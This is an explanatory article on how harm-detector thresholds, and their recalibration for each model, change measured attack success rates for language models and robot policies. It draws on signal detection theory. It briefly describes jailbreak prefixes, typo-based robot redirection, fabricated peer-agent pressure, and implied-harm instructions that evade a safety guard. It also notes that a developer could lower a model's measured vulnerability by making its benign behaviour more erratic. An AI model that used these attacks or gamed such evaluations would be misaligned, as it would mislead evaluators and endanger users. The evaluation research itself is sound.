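# Comparing attack success across models when harm detectors are recalibrated for each model

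## What does an attack success rate measure, and why recalibrate the harm detector for each model?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks on an AI model that an evaluation counts as successful. Researchers measure it by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and use it to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one. The model under attack, called the target model, can be a language model that answers in text or a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

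With thousands of runs to check, evaluators mostly use a harm detector to decide whether each attack worked. The detector can be a trained classifier, a second language model acting as a judge, or a physical rule such as a limit on contact force. It gives each run a harm score, and the evaluator picks a threshold above which a run counts as harmful. Some evaluators apply one threshold to every target model. Others set a separate threshold for each model, usually so that a fixed small share of that model's ordinary, unattacked runs scores above it. Both results are called "attack success rate", but the two procedures measure different things and can rank the same models differently.

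### From a run to a verdict

Suppose someone asks a language model for help building a phishing website, and the model refuses. An attacker then rewrites the request, perhaps by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", and this time the model answers. A judge takes the original request and the response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lays out the process in these steps and describes a jailbreak as transforming a harmful request, or changing the model's settings, to get the model to comply.

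The judge computes a harm score before it decides whether an attack succeeded. In a typical case from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of language-model judges against 6,642 human labels, the StrongREJECT judge scores each response between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as harmful. A response that scores 0.55 therefore counts as a complete success for the attacker, while one that scores 0.45 counts as a complete failure.

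Robot policies are also vulnerable to redirection, a different kind of attack that makes the model pursue the attacker's goal instead of its assigned task. In an example from *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changes "stove" to "staove" in the instruction "put the bowl on the stove", and the robot puts the bowl on the plate. A person would read the change as a typo. The attack counts as successful only if the robot reaches the attacker's target and fails the original task, and the altered text must stay close to the original without mentioning the plate. Attacks of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine robot policies. Success is judged by where the bowl ends up, so it doesn't require a cut-off on a harm score. A redirected robot can move gently, so a detector that scores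 force or collisions could miss the attack.

The verdicts are then combined into an attack success rate, a name that is a little misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rate is usually the share of attack goals met, however many attempts each goal took. They examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues in which one method scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The higher-scoring method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other generated only one. If a request has a 1% chance of working on any one try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Anyone comparing success rates therefore needs to check the number of tries before considering the detector.

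Once the number of tries is fixed, the rate is a function of the threshold. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), a study of altered images that cause models to describe a different picture, writes this out for N attacked examples with scores s₁ to s_N and a threshold τ:

ASR(τ) = 100 × (number of examples with sᵢ > τ) / N

The score there is the similarity between the model's description of the altered image and its description of the picture the attacker had in mind. The main results use a threshold of τ = 0.5, and an appendix sweeps τ from 0.1 to 0.9 for 19 target models. Raising the threshold can never increase the rate. How quickly the rate drops depends on how the model's scores are distributed, so a threshold that looks neutral can favour one model over another.

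### The same flag, as a measurement and as a defence

Evaluators use harm detectors to measure attacks, and developers often use the same detectors to stop them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge responses, so a flag means the attack worked. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) uses it to screen instructions before they reach a robot, so a flag means the defence caught an attack.

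The paper's experiment shows how badly a reader could go wrong by confusing the two roles. It attached harmful reasons to five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The harm was implied, stated as fact or announced outright. When it was only implied, Llama Guard 3 flagged 6% of the instructions, while human annotators recognised the intent in 82%. In the paper's terms, a harmful run "leaks" if the robot completes the task and the guard raises no flag, and 87% of the implied-harm runs leaked. A reader who mistook the 6% for an attack success rate would conclude that the system was nearly safe. When the harm was announced outright, the flag rate rose to 92% and the leak rate fell to 11%.

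Changing the threshold also has opposite effects in the two roles. A lower threshold makes the detector flag more runs, so the target model looks more vulnerable when the detector is used to measure attacks, while the system looks better protected, though with more false alarms, when the detector is used as a defense.

There is a precedent in face recognition, where researchers have long scored attacks with a separate threshold for each recognition network. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined methods that alter a photograph to mislead such networks. A "dodging" attack succeeds if the altered photograph's similarity to its owner falls below the threshold, and an "impersonation" attack succeeds if its similarity to somebody else rises above it. Many papers had copied the same four thresholds, which were meant to let through 1% of false matches but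 let through 2.3–5.4% on whole, uncropped photographs. Because the thresholds were too low, they understated success at dodging and overstated success at impersonation.

### Why evaluators recalibrate

The clearest evidence against a shared threshold comes from robots that were not under attack. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 robot policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and applied the same physical limits to all of them. One limit forbids pushing any object not involved in the task by more than 5 mm. On one group of tasks, InternVLA-M1 broke that limit in 7.0% of its 200 runs and GR00T-N1.7 in 25.5%. On another group, OpenVLA-7B exceeded a 200-newton limit on contact force in 0.5% of runs (a single run) and π-RL-130 in 12.0%.

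An attack with no effect would still "succeed" under the 5 mm limit about 7% of the time on InternVLA-M1 and about 25% of the time on GR00T-N1.7. If an evaluator reported only the attacked runs, GR00T-N1.7 would look more than three times as vulnerable.

The same difficulty is harder to see with language models, since no ruler exists for text. Models write at different lengths and in different styles, and both affect how detectors score them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses "model shift" to describe using a judge validated on one model's outputs to score another's. It warns that a model may look robust merely because its style of answering leads the judge to miss harmful content. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured success rates fall as target models write more tokens (the word fragments that make up their output).

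There is also some direct evidence that a fixed threshold can work well on one model and poorly on another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts robot failures, and compares a fixed threshold of 0.5 with calibrated ones on two policies, OpenVLA and π₀. The choice hardly mattered on OpenVLA. On π₀ the fixed threshold did noticeably worse, which the paper links to score distributions that differ between policies. A single calibrated threshold also did noticeably worse on π₀, and only a threshold that varied during the run performed well on both policies. The result therefore supports the claim that fixed thresholds transfer poorly more than it supports calibrating a single threshold for each model as the solution.

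### The usual rule

The standard recipe is short. Run the target model on benign tasks, score every run, sort the scores, and put the threshold at a high percentile. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as

τ_α = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

where C is the set of benign calibration examples, s(x) is the score of example x, and Q₁₋α is the value that a fraction α of the scores exceed. The chosen α is the intended false-positive rate on benign runs. They use 5% for comparison with earlier work and 1% as the stricter setting. Their detectors read the internal activity of four language models in order to catch jailbreaks, so a flag there means a caught attack, but the arithmetic is identical when the detector serves as a measuring instrument.

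Only a few runs determine the threshold. One of the calibration sets contains 200 prompts, so about ten scores lie above the threshold at α = 5% and about two at α = 1%.

*OGAM* (2026) applies a slightly more cautious version in a runtime monitor for robot policies, which uses each policy's own successful runs as its reference. With n scores in ascending order, it takes the one at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. For n = 200 and α = 0.05 this is the 191st score, which leaves nine above it. The extra 1 accounts for the next run, which is a new draw from outside the calibration set. At α = 0.05 the formula needs at least 19 benign runs, because with fewer the position would be past the end of the list.

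Setting a threshold for each detector differs from setting one for each target model. Karne and Balaji set each of their three guards to flag 1% of the same 10,000 benign chat prompts. This makes the guards comparable with one another but doesn't adjust for how each target model behaves. Per-model recalibration does. If it works as intended, the useless attack from the robot example scores about α on every target model, and the evaluator can attribute anything above α to the attack.

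### Two quantities under one name

An estimand is the quantity in the world that a reported number should estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues brought the term from statistics to attack success rates. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative social science, asks researchers to define this quantity in terms that make sense outside any statistical model. That is hard to do for an attack success rate when each model has its own detector threshold.

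An attack success rate can measure either absolute harm or departure from the benign range, which is the distribution of harm scores a model produces when nobody attacks it. Absolute harm is how often the harm score S of an attacked run exceeds a level h that is the same for every model, or P(S > h). A shared threshold estimates this. Departure is how often an attack pushes a model past its own usual limit, or P(S > qₘ), where qₘ is, say, the 95th percentile of model m's benign scores. Estimating departure requires a separate threshold for each model.

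In a hypothetical example, a careful robot displaces bystander objects by less than 4 mm in 95% of its ordinary runs, and a clumsy one by less than 12 mm. An attack then makes each robot push a glass 8 mm. Measured by absolute harm, with a threshold of 5 mm, the attack succeeds on both. Measured by departure from each robot's ordinary behavior, it succeeds only on the careful one. The clumsy robot then appears more robust because its ordinary runs already displace objects more.

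Fan and colleagues rule this outcome out by requiring every threshold to come from a safety standard, a hardware limit or some other outside reference "rather than from the evaluated policy distribution". This seems right for anyone deciding which robot to let into a kitchen, since the glass is equally displaced in both cases. But someone still has to choose the limit, and the choice affects the results. When they halved the force limit from 200 to 100 newtons, the average share of safe runs on LIBERO fell from 78.1% to 60.9%. A fixed limit is also a poor measure of what an attacker gained, because it attributes GR00T-N1.7's everyday shoving to the attack, so departure is the better measure for that purpose.

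Neither quantity can substitute for the other. In Karne and Balaji's experiment, the robot policy π₀.₅ completed 95.4% of tasks when the instruction implied a harmful purpose and 97.1% when the added reason was harmless. The physical task was the same in both conditions, so a detector of unusual movement would have found little, even though the robot did what the harmful request asked almost every time. In the opposite case, an attack that takes the careful robot from 1 mm to 4.5 mm would exceed its benign range but stay under the 5 mm limit. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) concludes more generally that the ranking of AI agents under one estimand is no evidence of their ranking under another.

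Some definitions combine both. *EnvTrap* (2026) tests robots in scenes whose surroundings contain a trap, and pairs each with a matched safe scene. An attack succeeds only if the robot finishes the safe episode without a hazard and the trap episode turns hazardous. The criterion for a hazard is absolute, but which pairs can count as successes depends on the robot's own behaviour when it isn't attacked. This keeps the robot's ordinary errors out of the numerator. The denominator still includes every pair, so if a robot completes only half of its safe episodes, the attack success rate cannot exceed 50%, even if every trap episode ends in a hazard.

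## How does signal detection theory separate discriminability from the placement of a threshold?

An attack success rate, whether it measures absolute harm or departure from the benign range, can rise because the attack raised the scores or because someone lowered the threshold, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Statisticians and psychologists developed its modern form in the early 1950s to study how people detect faint signals. A listener who reports more tones than another may have better hearing or may just say yes more readily. Researchers can tell which by including trials with no tone. The counterpart here is to run the target model without an attack and count how many runs the threshold flags.

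### Two distributions and a threshold

Harm scores vary from run to run, with or without an attack. If the attack does anything harmful, attacked runs should score higher on average than benign runs, but the two distributions usually overlap, and a threshold divides both. The hit rate, H, is the share of attacked runs that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate, F, is the share of benign runs that do. In the simplest version of the theory, both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide.

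A worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, applies directly to harm detectors. In the detector version, benign scores have a mean of 0, attacked scores have a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. Then 93.32% of attacked runs and 30.85% of benign runs score above the threshold.

In practice an evaluator often has only the two rates and must work backwards. The function z, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. If 93.32% of attacked runs score above the threshold, it lies z(0.9332) = 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. For the benign runs z(0.3085) = −0.5, so the threshold lies half a standard deviation above their mean. The two means are therefore 2 standard deviations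 apart. This distance is the discriminability:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion c locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two means. The midpoint lies d′/2 above the benign mean and the threshold lies −z(F) above it, so subtracting one from the other gives

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

In the example, c is −½(1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. A negative value means a lenient threshold, which flags many runs of both kinds, and a positive value means a strict one. Because c is measured relative to the distributions, it also changes when a distribution moves and the threshold stays fixed.

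Now keep both distributions fixed and move only the threshold:

| False-positive rate on benign runs (F) | Hit rate on attacked runs (H) | d′ | c | H − F | H / F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% | 93.3% | 2 | −0.50 | 62 points | 3.0 |
| 15.9% | 84.1% | 2 | 0 | 68 points | 5.3 |
| 5% | 63.9% | 2 | 0.64 | 59 points | 12.8 |
| 1% | 37.2% | 2 | 1.33 | 36 points | 37.2 |

The attack is the same in every row, but an evaluator who reports only the hit rate could report a success rate anywhere from 37% to 93%.

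Adding the benign runs doesn't help if the evaluator then combines all the results into one accuracy figure. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two language models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, tested on when to call an outside tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of accuracy on cases that need a call and accuracy on cases that don't) were 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

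Accuracy can rank models in the opposite order from d′. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the request in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a higher d′ than GPT-5.2 (3.29 against 2.40) but predicted correctly less often (80.0% against 88.9%). Its criterion was −0.86, meaning it predicted refusal far too readily.

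### The ROC curve and the area under it

The rows of the table are points on one curve. Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Its equation follows from the definition of d′. Rearranging gives z(H) = d′ + z(F), and applying Φ, the function that turns standard deviations back into proportions, gives

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

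A strict threshold puts the detector near the bottom left corner of the ROC plot, where it flags almost nothing, and a lenient one puts it near the top right. When d′ = 0, the curve is the diagonal, and the detector flags attacked and benign runs equally often at every threshold. A larger d′ bows the curve towards the top left corner.

The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign run. Under the simple model, the difference between two such scores has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the area is Φ(d′/√2). For d′ = 2, the area is 0.92. An area of 0.5 means the scores carry no information about whether a run was attacked. An evaluator can also compute the area without assuming any shape for the distributions, by pairing every attacked run with every benign run and taking the fraction of pairs in which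 the attacked run scores higher, with ties counted as half.

### How a single threshold misled psychologists

*When more data steer us wrong* (Rotello, Heit and Dubé, 2015) describes the consequences of a research field overlooking this distinction for decades, with police lineups as one example. In a simultaneous lineup, a witness sees all the photographs together. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees them one at a time. Researchers compared the two by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. A review of 72 tests with 13,143 participants found a ratio of 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones, and about a third of US police precincts came to use sequential lineups.

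The ratio is H/F. In the last column of the table above, it rises from 3 to 37 only because the threshold becomes stricter, while d′ stays at 2. A procedure that makes witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone will therefore look better on this measure even if they are no better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. None of the studies that used ROC curves instead, with 5,411 participants in total, found sequential lineups more accurate, and all found some evidence that they were less accurate.

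Psychologists still disagree about how much simultaneous lineups improve discriminability over sequential ones. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, fitted detection models to old and new experiments and found that sequential lineups made witnesses more cautious, with little or no difference in discriminability. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, estimated a d′ of 1.96 for simultaneous and 1.69 for sequential lineups in a laboratory study of 6,230 people, and of 2.93 and 2.03 in Houston police data. Kaesler and colleagues modelled lineups that stop at the first identification, whereas witnesses in the laboratory study and in Houston saw every photograph. Neither analysis supports the sequential advantage that police forces had acted on.

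The second case concerns logic puzzles. People accept an invalid argument far more often if its conclusion is believable. The measured ROC curves were bowed, and the results for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve, so people were discriminating equally well but applying a laxer standard to believable conclusions. For about thirty years, psychologists had thought that people also reason better when the conclusion is unbelievable, because H − F, the gap between acceptance of valid and of invalid arguments, was larger for those conclusions. But H − F also changes with the threshold, from 68 points to 36 in the table. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018), a later analysis of 22 studies with 993 participants, also found that believability has no general effect on discriminability, though the effect depends on differences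 between individuals.

Replication couldn't have exposed either mistake, because the differences in H/F and H − F were real and recurred every time. Larger samples made matters worse by making a difference in criterion more likely to appear as a statistically significant difference in "accuracy". An attack success rate is more sensitive to differences in criterion than either measure, since it uses only the hit rate. If one model's threshold flags 16% of its benign runs and another's flags 1%, an attack with a d′ of 2 on both will have measured success rates of 84% on the first and 37% on the second. Using ten times as many prompts would narrow the error bars but wouldn't reduce this gap.

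Areas under ROC curves are not comparable between tasks that are built differently. Kaesler and colleagues show that the shape of a lineup's curve depends on how many photographs it contains, even if the witness's memory is equally good throughout. The number of tries per attack has a similar effect. Suppose an attack does nothing, but the evaluator makes ten tries, keeps the highest harm score and compares it with the score of a single benign run. All eleven scores come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the "attacked" score exceeds the benign one 10 times out of 11. This gives a useless attack an area of 0.91. To avoid this, the benign score should also be the highest of ten tries.

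### When the distributions differ in width

An attack may widen the distribution of scores as well as raise its mean, which is a reason to doubt the convenient assumption of equal widths here. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 without the attack, and the attack raises the score by 4 on half of the runs and has no effect on the other half. The mean then rises by 2, and the standard deviation rises to about 2.2.

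When the benign and attacked score distributions have unequal widths, the d′ computed from one pair of rates depends on the threshold. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attacked scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold that flags 5% of benign runs flags 57% of attacked ones, which gives a d′ of 1.82. A threshold that flags 1% of benign runs flags 44% of attacked ones, which gives 2.16, and one that flags 30.85% of benign runs gives 1.25. The attack and both score distributions are the same in all three cases, so a difference in d′ between two models could come from their thresholds.

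The usual remedy is to divide the distance between the means by a pooled width:

d_a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₀² + σ₁²)/2)

Here μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those of the attacked scores. If σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, d_a equals d′. In the example, d_a is 2/√2.5, or 1.26, wherever the threshold lies. The area under the ROC curve is Φ(d_a/√2), which is 0.81 in the example.

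Detectors with the same area under the curve can perform differently at a strict threshold. Two equally wide distributions with a d′ of 1.26 give the same area as the example, 0.81, but a threshold that flags 1% of benign runs would catch only 14% of attacked runs, compared with 44% in the example. Evaluators who use strict thresholds should check the end of the curve with few false positives as well as the area.

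### Testing the normal model

The formula for d′ assumes that both distributions are normal and equally wide. One pair of rates can't test this, since some value of d′ and c will fit any pair exactly. Several thresholds can. For each one, the evaluator computes H and F, converts both with z, and plots z(H) against z(F). If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line:

z(H) = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ + (σ₀/σ₁) · z(F)

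The slope s is the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the attacked scores. A slope of 1 means the two are equal, and a slope below 1 means the attacked scores vary more. If the line bends systematically, the normal model doesn't fit. The attack that works on half of the runs would bend the line because its scores form two humps.

Psychologists have to ask people for confidence ratings to get more than one point on the ROC curve. A harm detector that returns a graded score gives many points without that step, but a judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" gives a single point, which leaves the assumption untested. The raw scores needn't look normal, because an ROC curve depends only on their order. The test is whether the same order-preserving rescaling would make both distributions normal. No rescaling can separate tied scores, though, which matters if a detector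 gives hundreds of runs a score of 0.

The equal-width assumption is worth checking because results from other tasks differ. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how well the probability that three small language models assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52, so equal widths never held. For one model the plotted slope was 0.63, but the width ratio from a fitted normal model was 0.88. The two should agree if the distributions are normal. Trippas and colleagues found no systematic asymmetry in the curves for logic puzzles, and the equal-width model was adequate. Neither study tested harm scores, so those need their own check.

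The fitted line also gives d_a. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) states the formula as √(2/(1 + s²)) times the intercept, which for a single point equals √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]. Cacioli prints a version with s attached to z(H) instead. That version would be right if s were the inverse ratio, but the paper defines s as the noise width divided by the signal width, so anyone copying the formula should check which ratio they have.

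### Rates of 0 and 1

If the detector flags no benign runs, F is 0 and z(F) is minus infinity. This happens often at strict thresholds. A threshold that flags 1% of benign runs on average will flag none of 100 new ones about 37% of the time.

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of flagged runs and 1 to the total number of runs, separately for attacked and benign runs, before computing the rates. Advocates apply it to every model, even if neither of its rates is 0 or 1. The main alternative changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of runs. In the simulations of Hautus (1995), *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values of d′*, the log-linear correction was less biased and always underestimated d′, while the alternative could err in either direction.

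Neither rule supplies the missing information. If the detector flags 60 of 100 attacked runs and no benign ones, the corrected d′ is 3.06 with 200 benign runs and 2.23 with 20. This difference comes entirely from the number of benign runs, so models being compared should have the same number. A d′ based on a corrected zero is better read as "large" than as a measurement.

### Three detection problems

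The formulas need only two kinds of case and a yes-or-no response. In attack evaluations, at least three different questions fit that description:

| Who responds | Positive cases | Negative cases | "Yes" means | What d′ measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm detector | Attacked runs | Benign runs | The detector flags the run | How far the attack moves this model's harm scores |
| Harm detector | Truly harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | The detector flags the output | How well the detector recognises harm |
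| Target model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | The model refuses | How well the model's refusals track harm |

The examples so far concern attacked and benign runs, where the hit rate is the attack success rate. Telling truly harmful outputs from harmless ones requires someone, usually a human annotator, to establish which are harmful. When the task is to tell unsafe requests from safe ones, the target model makes the decision. For example, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, count refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

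A detector can separate harmful from harmless outputs well even when attacked and benign runs differ little. For example, a detector that flags 95% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 3.3. If an attack produces a harmful output in one run out of ten and benign runs produce none, the detector flags 14% of attacked runs (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5%) and 5% of benign runs. The d′ for attacked against benign runs is then only about 0.6, because the attack rarely succeeds.

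A detector can also have a high d′ for separating attacked runs from benign ones without being able to detect harm. If an attack makes the model produce strange text and the detector responds to the strangeness, it might flag 90% of attacked runs and 5% of benign ones, for a d′ of 2.9. But if it flags harmful and harmless attacked outputs equally often, its d′ for harm among those outputs is zero. An evaluator who saw only the 2.9 might wrongly conclude that the detector identifies harm.

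The target model's own discriminability is another separate quantity. In Karne and Balaji's kitchen experiment, the robot policy π₀.₅ finished nearly as many tasks when the instruction implied a harmful purpose as when the added reason was harmless. Even if every unfinished task counts as a refusal, d′ is only about 0.2. A language model could instead refuse every harmful request and no harmless one when users ask plainly, and still comply with a jailbreak.

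Even for a single model, d′ depends on which cases are being distinguished. Gondil's d′ of 3.29 for Llama 3.1 405B measures how well the model predicts its own refusals. A model that refused every question about gardening, and predicted those refusals, could score just as high without recognising any harm.

Discriminability partly carries over between closely related tasks. Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether using a given tool would be wise in a described situation, such as running a humidifier in a damp room, and compared the results with four other tests of when to act. Among the 18 models with reliable estimates on both sides of the comparison, those that discriminated better on the new test tended to have a higher d′ on three of the four others. The criterion mostly did not carry over, since its correlation was near zero on three of the tests and depended on three models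 on the fourth.

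## How does recalibrating for each model change the rates and the ranking?

Comparing two target models involves four score distributions, a benign one and an attacked one for each model. If all four are normal, the success rates have short formulas under both a shared threshold and per-model thresholds. These formulas show what recalibration removes from the comparison and what it adds.

### The two formulas

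Let a model's benign scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ. An attack raises the mean by δ, the displacement, so attacked scores have mean μ + δ, and their standard deviation is s. The success rate at a shared threshold t is the share of attacked scores above t:

shared-threshold rate = Φ((μ + δ − t)/s)

For a per-model threshold, the evaluator first finds the score that a fraction α of benign runs exceed. This is μ + z(1−α)σ, where z(1−α) is 1.645 for α = 5% and 2.326 for α = 1%. Putting it in place of t gives

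per-model rate = Φ((μ + δ − μ − z(1−α)σ)/s) = Φ((δ − z(1−α)σ)/s)

Recalibrating for each model makes the success rate depend on the benign spread σ instead of the benign mean μ. Under a shared threshold, a model whose ordinary runs score high gets a higher success rate for the same displacement, however much those runs vary. Under a per-model threshold, the mean score of ordinary runs no longer matters, but a model whose ordinary runs vary more gets a lower rate. Benign behaviour therefore still affects the comparison after recalibration.

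With δ = 0 and s = σ, the attack has no effect and the per-model formula gives α, as it should. An attack that doubles the spread without changing the mean has a 21% success rate at α = 5%, because it produces more extreme runs in both directions and only the high ones exceed the threshold.

The attacked spread s appears in both formulas and controls how sensitive the rate is to the threshold. If attacked scores cluster tightly, a small change in the threshold can change how nearly all of them are classified. Tehabsim and colleagues found an extreme case in which a jailbreak detector on Llama-2 caught 11% of one family of attacks when it flagged 5.4% of benign prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.942, and two equally wide normal distributions with that area would give a hit rate of about 73% at the stricter setting instead of 11%. An evaluator can use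 the formulas to work out which way a rate will move and why, but should count the runs above the threshold to get the rate itself.

### Three models and a reversal

Suppose an evaluator uses the 95th percentile of model A's benign scores, 1.645, as the threshold for three models. The evaluator then repeats the analysis with a separate threshold for each model at α = 5%.

| Model | Benign scores (mean, SD) | Attacked scores (mean, SD) | Benign runs above 1.645 | Success rate at shared threshold 1.645 | Model's own threshold | Success rate at own threshold |
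|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 5% | 64% | 1.645 | 64% |
| B | 1, 1 | 2.5, 1 | 26% | 80% | 2.645 | 44% |
| C | 0, 1.5 | 2, 1 | 14% | 64% | 2.467 | 32% |

On the same runs, B looks more vulnerable than A under the shared threshold and less vulnerable under per-model thresholds. Both results are correct because B's attacked runs score higher than A's, but the attack shifts B's scores less from their starting point (by 1.5 instead of 2).

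The expression inside Φ shows where each difference comes from, because its parts add up. All three models have s = 1, so the expression is μ + δ − t. The differences from model A, in standard deviations, are:

| Comparison | Benign mean | Displacement | Threshold | Total | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A, shared threshold | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 80% against 64% |
| B against A, per-model thresholds | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 44% against 64% |
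| C against A, shared threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64% against 64% |
| C against A, per-model thresholds | 0 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 32% against 64% |

B's rate falls from 80% to 44% entirely because its threshold rose, by exactly as much as B's benign mean exceeds A's. The remaining gap between A and B comes from the difference in displacement. The gap between A and C comes entirely from C's threshold, which rose because C's benign scores are more spread out.

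In percentage points, unlike standard deviations, the contribution of each change depends on which is made first. At the shared threshold, the rate is 64% for A and 80% for B. Changing the benign mean first raises the rate from 64% to 91%, and the smaller displacement then lowers it to 80%, so the benign mean accounts for 27 points. Changing the displacement first lowers the rate to 44%, and the benign mean then accounts for 36 points. Anyone reporting that benign behaviour accounts for 27 points should therefore give the order of the changes, or use standard deviations instead.

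Model C has the same problem as the clumsy robot, which looked robust only because its ordinary runs already displaced objects more. C's attacked runs have the same distribution of harm scores as A's, yet its attack success rate is half of A's. A developer could therefore lower a model's measured rate by making its ordinary behaviour more erratic or less safe.

When the attacked spreads are equal, the model with the higher attacked mean ranks as more vulnerable under a shared threshold. Per-model thresholds reverse the ranking if that model's threshold exceeds the other's by more than its attacked mean does. B's attacked mean is 0.5 higher than A's and its threshold is 1 higher, so the ranking reverses. If B's attacked mean had been 3.2, B would have ranked as more vulnerable under both methods.

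The choice of α can also change the ranking when models' benign spreads differ. At α = 5%, B has a higher rate than C (44% against 32%), but at α = 20%, C's rate is higher (77% against 74%). They tie at α of about 16%, where z(1−α) = 1. A stricter α reduces the rate more for models with wide benign distributions. At α = 1%, C's rate is 7%, while A's is 37%.

### Re-scoring the same attacked runs

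*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) has the closest real data to this example. It tested four open language models on multiple-choice questions. Each model's system keeps every answer to which the model assigns at least a minimum probability. Hu and Su set that minimum so that the system keeps the correct answer on 90% of questions when the model works alone. In the attack, the model also sees six fabricated messages from other agents, all endorsing the same wrong answer.

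If a lost correct answer counts as a success for the attacker, this is a per-model threshold at α = 10%, with the score running in the opposite direction. Hu and Su scored the same attacked answers with one minimum for all four models and with a separate minimum for each:

| Model | Attack success, shared threshold | Attack success, per-model threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 28% |
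| Gemma-2-9B | 9.4% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 39% |

Recalibrating for each model moves Llama from the most robust of the four to the second most vulnerable. Llama had appeared immune because the other three models pulled the shared minimum down to about 0.0004, and Llama rarely goes that low even under attack. When working alone, those three gave the correct answer a probability below 0.001 on 12% to 21% of questions, compared with 1.7% for Llama. Llama's own minimum was about 32 times higher than the shared one.

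Llama also had the lowest average confidence of the four, so comparing benign means would not have revealed the problem. It depended on the extreme end of the benign distribution. In the normal model, μ and σ completely determine that end, but real scores can have similar means and very different tails.

Another measure from Hu and Su gives some independent support for the per-model ranking. They counted how often each model abandoned its own correct answer under pressure, which needs no threshold. The order was Gemma (16%), Mistral (31%), Llama (49%) and Qwen (76%), the same as in the right-hand column. We would partly expect this agreement, since both measure how far the attack changes a model's behaviour. Still, the 49% shows that 0.7% was a poor description of what happened to Llama.

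The result also depends on α. With per-model thresholds at α = 5%, the success rate falls to about 10% on Qwen and 12% on Mistral, so most of the large gap between them disappears.

Another drawback of a shared threshold calculated from pooled benign runs is that it depends on which models are in the comparison. When Hu and Su removed Llama from the pool, the shared minimum dropped to a quarter of its previous value. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of benign runs from models A and B and flags the top 5%, the threshold is about 2.34. Adding B to the study this way lowers A's success rate from 64% to 37%, while B's rate is 56%.

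Hu and Su's score measures the probability of a correct answer, not harm. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment with a harm detector, which would score the same attacked runs from several target models once with a shared threshold and once with per-model thresholds. This would be easy to do because it needs only stored scores from benign and attacked runs.

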